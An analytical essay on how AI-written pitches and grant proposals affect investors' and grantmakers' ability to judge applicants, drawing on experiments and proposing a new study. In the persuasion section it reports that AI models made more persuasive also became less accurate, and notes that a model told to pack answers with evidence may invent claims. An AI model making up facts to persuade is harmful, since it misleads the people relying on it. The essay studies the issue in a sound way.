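Courts rarely enforce a promise about AGI, so investors and grantmakers have to judge it before they pay. For most applicants, that judgement starts with a text such as an email, a business plan or a grant proposal. A convincing plan used to be evidence that the applicant knew the field, because it was far harder to write without that knowledge. Applicants can now get one from an AI model in minutes, whether or not they know the field.

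### How a better pitch can carry less information

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) treats the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, a boost from AI, and noise. The evaluator wants to know the expertise but sees only the total. In the model, everyone ends up making the same effort, so the evaluator can allow for it, and could also allow for the AI boost if it were the same for everyone. Screening becomes harder because some people gain more from AI than others, and the evaluator can't see who.

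It therefore matters whether experts or novices gain more. In the model, this is the covariance between boost and expertise, which is positive if experts gain more and negative if novices do. The evaluator's average squared error is (1 − ρ²)σ², where σ² is the variance of expertise among applicants and ρ is the correlation between expertise and pitch quality.

Suppose expertise and noise both have a variance of 1. Without AI, expertise accounts for half the variation in pitches, so ρ² is 0.5 and the average error is 0.5. An evaluator who ignored the pitches and assumed every applicant was average would have an error of 1. Now suppose everyone can use AI, and the boost has a variance of 0.25. If c is the covariance between expertise and the boost, ρ² becomes (1 + c)² / (2.25 + 2c).

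| Situation | Covariance | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Novices gain more | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The boost is unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Experts gain more | +0.4 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

With these numbers, AI makes screening worse unless the covariance is above about 0.11, which means experts must gain enough to outweigh the confusion that uneven boosts create. That can happen. Cowgill and colleagues describe an informal test in which a trained artist and a novice made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made them. Both improved with the generator, but the artist improved more because of having the vocabulary to ask for particular techniques.

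### What happened when people used ChatGPT

The published version of *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports two experiments from 2023, one on hiring and one on start-up investing. In these, 343 people wrote job applications or start-up pitches, some in a field where they had experience and some in a field where they had none. They wrote each text alone and could then use ChatGPT to improve it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing each read at least eight texts, knowing which ones ChatGPT had helped with, and estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

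ChatGPT raised the average text's reading level from final-year high school to final-year university, but readers' average rating rose only from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5. On average, readers correctly allowed for ChatGPT's help, putting the chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without it. But the texts became more alike, and readers' errors in telling experts from novices rose by 4–9%. Readers were willing to pay 6–9% more, or a little over $2 per pitch, for costlier evidence such as a background check or market research.

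The evidence that errors rose is weaker than the headline figure implies. The rise appears in readers' uncertainty and in the logarithm of their squared errors, but the plain average of the squared errors only went from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. Even without ChatGPT, the pitches revealed very little about expertise. Readers gave 36% of the real experts, and 32% of the novices, a better than 60% chance of being experts. Answering 50% every time would have produced an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the readers' average with or without ChatGPT.

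Readers' errors rose by nearly a fifth for writers from English-speaking countries but fell by roughly 15% for writers from countries where English isn't a main language. They probably fell because an education entrepreneur in Poland knows the field's English terms and can correct ChatGPT's mistakes, while a Polish novice can't. This reversal is also tentative, because it was statistically significant for readers' errors but not for their uncertainty.

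The participants were online survey workers earning about $12 an hour, and nobody got a job or an investment. But Cowgill and colleagues cite two studies that found similar results on Freelancer.com, where people compete for real work.

### AI-written business plans

In an early experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) took ten applications to a European start-up accelerator, five accepted and five rejected. They gave GPT-3.5 each founder's description of the problem and had it write the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers. 250 Americans with investing experience then each rated ten plans, seeing either the founder's or the AI's version of each, without knowing that AI had written any of them.

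The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the founders' versions. Evaluators recommended accepting the founders' versions 57% of the time and the AI versions five percentage points more often. The researchers had also used AI to correct the founders' grammar, so spelling doesn't explain the difference.

AI raised the scores of the plans that the accelerator had rejected by 0.29 standard deviations, but did not raise the scores of the accepted plans. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.55 standard deviations in the founders' own versions to 0.26 in the AI versions. AI thus removed about half of the difference that evaluators could use to tell the groups apart, much as it does in the model when novices gain more. Ten businesses are too few for a firm conclusion, and GPT-3.5 was a weak language model by the standards of 2026. A current one might close the rest of the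 gap, or it might improve the accepted plans too.

People often quote a much larger effect from a survey by Clarify Capital, a company that arranges business loans. According to *GPT-4 Outperforms Humans in Pitch Deck Effectiveness Among Investors and Business Owners*, 80% of 250 investors and 250 business owners found GPT-4's pitch decks convincing, while 39% found human ones convincing. *Ghost Framing Theory* (Nyilasy, 2026) cites these figures as evidence without mentioning their weaknesses. Clarify doesn't say how many decks it used or how it found its respondents, and it reports no statistical tests. Nobody invested any money. The human decks came from companies that had already raised funds, whereas GPT-4 wrote its decks from prompts about an industry. The companies in GPT-4's decks were apparently imaginary, so it could invent their customers and markets too. The survey therefore can't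 show whether GPT-4's decks did better because of the writing or because of the businesses they described.

Founders who use AI only to edit a pitch may still end up making a different promise. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared AI edits with human edits of the same texts and found that AI changed the meaning significantly and used more emotional and argumentative language. An AI edit could turn a cautious sentence about what a system might do into a confident one, and a hurried founder might not notice.

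### Grant proposals

Researchers can look for AI's effects outside an experiment in grant proposals, because agencies receive enough of them. For *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals that researchers at two large American universities had sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They estimated how much of each abstract AI had modified by comparing its words with those in abstracts from 2021 and in AI rewrites of those 2021 abstracts. From 2023 on, the proposals fell into two groups, one with almost no trace of AI and one in which AI had apparently modified 10–15% of the sentences.

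Qian and colleagues found that an NIH proposal with heavy AI use (at the 75th percentile) had about a four-percentage-point better chance of funding than one with light use (at the 25th). They detected no difference at the NSF. They compared proposals by the same researcher, so the NIH result doesn't simply mean that more capable researchers use AI more. But researchers may have used AI mostly for their safer projects, which the NIH might have funded anyway.

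Projects with more AI use were also less distinctive, meaning closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, heavy use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. The wording alone probably doesn't explain this, since having AI rewrite old abstracts hardly changed their distinctiveness. NIH projects with heavy AI use later produced about 5% more papers, but their number of highly cited papers was not significantly higher.

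A funder looking for unusual ideas should worry more about AI steering applicants toward what has already won funding than about AI polishing their pitches. In 2010, when most researchers avoided mentioning AGI, advice from a model trained on successful proposals might well have been for DeepMind's founders to leave it out, whereas the same kind of advice in 2026 might be to include it.

AI use in grant writing is becoming harder to measure. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of funded projects for 68 words and phrases that AI models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, these became 52% more common at the NSF, 27% more common at the NIH and 54% more common at UK Research and Innovation. By 2026 they had fallen well below their peak at the NSF and UK Research and Innovation, but were still rising at the NIH. Naser can't tell whether the declines occurred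 because researchers are using less AI, newer models use these words less, or writers have learned to delete them.

This makes a ban difficult to enforce. Qian and colleagues report that in July 2025 the NIH announced it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work. The same notice limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. The limit is much easier to apply, because the NIH can count applications without knowing whether AI wrote them. It also makes applicants choose their best ideas, because each proposal uses up one of their six applications. This partly replaces the effort that AI removed from writing a proposal.

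Human reviewers cannot identify AI-written proposals reliably enough to enforce a ban on them. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four reviewers recognised 79% of the AI-written physics proposals but mistook 28% of the human-written ones for AI-written. An agency that acted on such judgments would reject many honest applicants. The best AI models made almost no mistakes on the same task, although a smaller one missed a third of the AI-written proposals. Real applications are harder to classify, because a researcher may supply the idea, let AI draft the text and then rewrite half of it.

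### When AI does the reading

Investors, by contrast, have too much to read. Vismara, Latifi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, tested an AI agent on a database of 61,814 young companies held by Freigeist Capital, a German venture firm. They estimate that the agent worked 537 times as fast as a human analyst, assuming the analyst needs two hours per company. On that assumption, getting through the database would take one analyst about 60 working years and the agent under ten days.

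The agent was sorting companies into categories, and the study measured how distinct and compact those categories were. It deliberately didn't measure whether the agent favoured companies that later succeeded, because a venture firm's investment itself makes success more likely. The study therefore shows that AI can usefully organise a very long list of companies, but not that it can pick the ones that will succeed. One of the study's authors works at Freigeist.

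Other studies have compared AI's judgements with those of investors. Csaszar and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the human judges' average scores. In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025) had AI models score 600 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank* on eight factors. A second program used those scores to predict, with 85% accuracy, whether the investors would offer a deal. Both studies measure how closely AI matches human judgements of a pitch, and an AI screener that imitates investors perfectly will also share their mistakes, including the bias towards cheerful founders seen among accelerators.

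AI screeners may favor pitches written by AI. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues gave five AI models pairs of texts describing the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The AI judges chose the AI-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. Human judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36% of the time. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for fiction. AI judges scored AI-written stories higher than human-written ones, which did not match human readers' judgments, even though the stories were not labeled as human or AI.

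Founders probably gain little by writing a pitch with the same model a fund uses to read it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed Laurito's data to see whether models favoured their own writing more than other models' writing. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to 4.6 points. The models favoured AI-written text whichever model had produced it. One model also chose the first text 92% of the time in one set of comparisons, so a fund that shows an AI model two pitches should show them in both orders.

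### AI on both sides

Nyilasy theorizes that founders who write their pitches with AI make a better first impression, that they gain even more when the investor also screens with AI, and that founders who write unaided then lose out. He expects these effects to fade once the founder and investor get to know each other. He hasn't tested any of this, but the experiments on AI judges make the extra gain from AI screening plausible.

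Investors are using AI to review pitches. Antler, a global venture firm, screens applications with AI. Flybridge Capital Partners has a program that reads a pitch deck and drafts the memo explaining why to invest. Ada Ventures offers founders instant AI feedback on their decks, including how well their company fits what the fund is looking for.

Feedback of this kind helps an inexperienced founder, but it also lets anyone practise against the screener. Suppose that rewording a pitch, without changing the business, typically moves its score about 5 points up or down. If a founder has AI write 100 versions and submits the best, it will score about 12 points above the average version, even though the founder has learned nothing and the business is no better. If every applicant does this, the scores rise together and the ranking stays roughly the same. If only some do, the fund will favour applicants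 who persist with the software.

A fund could make this harder by keeping its scoring private, or by extracting the factual claims from every pitch and having AI rewrite them in the same plain format. Rewriting would remove differences in style but would not show whether the claims were true.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A founder can also use AI to answer investors' questions, and recent experiments suggest that AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed text. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. Talking with a model changed people's opinions 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

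The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than telling a model only to be as persuasive as possible, and led one version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI model each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

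Most of the AI models' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were about equally likely to feel that their partner had made things up whether or not the partner's claims were false.

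Persuasive AI can be accurate. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. The danger is in demanding more evidence than exists. A company with thousands of customers can give a model plenty of true facts, but a laboratory with no product has very few, so a model told to fill every answer with evidence may invent some.

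The persuasive effect of talking to AI fades. Five to ten months later, the average change in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, people who had talked to the AI were not detectably more generous. This matters less if an investor has already signed, but it is another argument for paying in stages, because a second payment six months later would come after most of the effect had faded.

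Telling people they are dealing with AI, or with an advertiser, may not protect them much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 27% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when a chatbot only listed such books first. When it actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even though the books were labeled "Sponsored" and the shoppers had been warned. The readers in Cowgill's experiment also knew when ChatGPT had helped. Knowing this let them discount the better writing on average, but it didn't help them find the experts.

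All these participants were members of the public with little at stake and no time to check what they read. Venture firms can check a founder's claims before they invest, so the results probably apply better to the individual investors who can now buy AI companies' shares on their phones.

### What carries over to AGI companies

Better writing probably would not have changed the largest seed rounds much, because investors were mainly backing the founders' records. Text matters more when investors don't know the founders, when the application goes to a public agency, and when someone is deciding whether to read further.

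AI-written pitches could still affect the large deals indirectly. Cowgill and colleagues asked participants what they would use if they couldn't rely on text. Those judging start-ups most often chose market research, those hiring chose interviews, and both groups also valued information about the person's background. A neolab has no market to research, so its investors are left with interviews and the founder's record. If any competent person can produce an excellent research plan, investors may rely even more on famous names. An unknown researcher with a better method would then find it harder to get a hearing, even with a proposal that AI had helped improve.

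Some laboratories could fairly object that investors should be judging their use of AI. Mirendil, for example, argues that very small teams can do frontier research with AI agents. If its founders had agents write an excellent pitch, the pitch would be a small demonstration of the product. Cowgill's model treats the AI boost as a distraction from expertise, though the paper acknowledges that employers might come to value skill with AI for its own sake.

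An investor who uses Claude to analyse Anthropic's prospectus is relying on a product of the company under review, and one who uses ChatGPT is relying on a product of its main competitor. Żatuchin's result is only mildly reassuring, because it concerns which prose a model favours, not whether it favours the company that made it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that companies that build persuasive models could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for. An investor can guard against the simplest form of this bias by giving the same documents to models from several companies and looking into any disagreement.

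### An experiment on dangerous projects

No published study appears to have tested AI-written pitches for projects that could seriously harm outsiders. Promised benefits tend to make a technology seem safer, and AI's more emotional wording might strengthen that effect. But AI companies train their models to mention risks, so a model might describe a danger that an excited founder would leave out.

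Researchers could find out by preparing fact files on eight imaginary AI projects and turning each one into eight pitches. The pitches would differ in three respects:

| What varies | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Author | An experienced founder | An AI model |
| Stated benefit | A specific saving for customers | The transformation of science and the economy |
| Stated danger | None | A specific way in which the system could escape control |

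Both authors would work from the same file and instructions about what to include. Each investor or grantmaker would read one version of each project's pitch and never learn who wrote it. They would say how much they would invest, how likely the project was to succeed, and how likely it was to cause serious harm. They would also list the safety conditions they would want in the contract and say how much they would pay for an independent test.

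A lower estimate of danger could be correct, so the researchers would need to compare it with estimates from safety specialists who had read the full fact files without any pitch. If half the files contained a serious flaw in the safeguards, the researchers could also test whether the pitch made readers worse at telling the flawed projects from the sound ones. That screening accuracy matters more than whether AI makes every project look a little safer.

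The experiment would have to be large. In earlier research on other technologies, praise lowered perceived risk by about half a point out of ten. If AI authorship doubled that effect and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the researchers would need about 3,100 ratings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get these from 400 investors rating eight pitches each. If AI authorship added only a quarter of a point, they would need four times as many ratings.

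An afternoon would be enough to run the same 64 pitches through AI screeners. A fund would want to know whether its screener gave higher scores to pitches that left out the danger. If it did, the partners might never see the founders who were frank about the danger.
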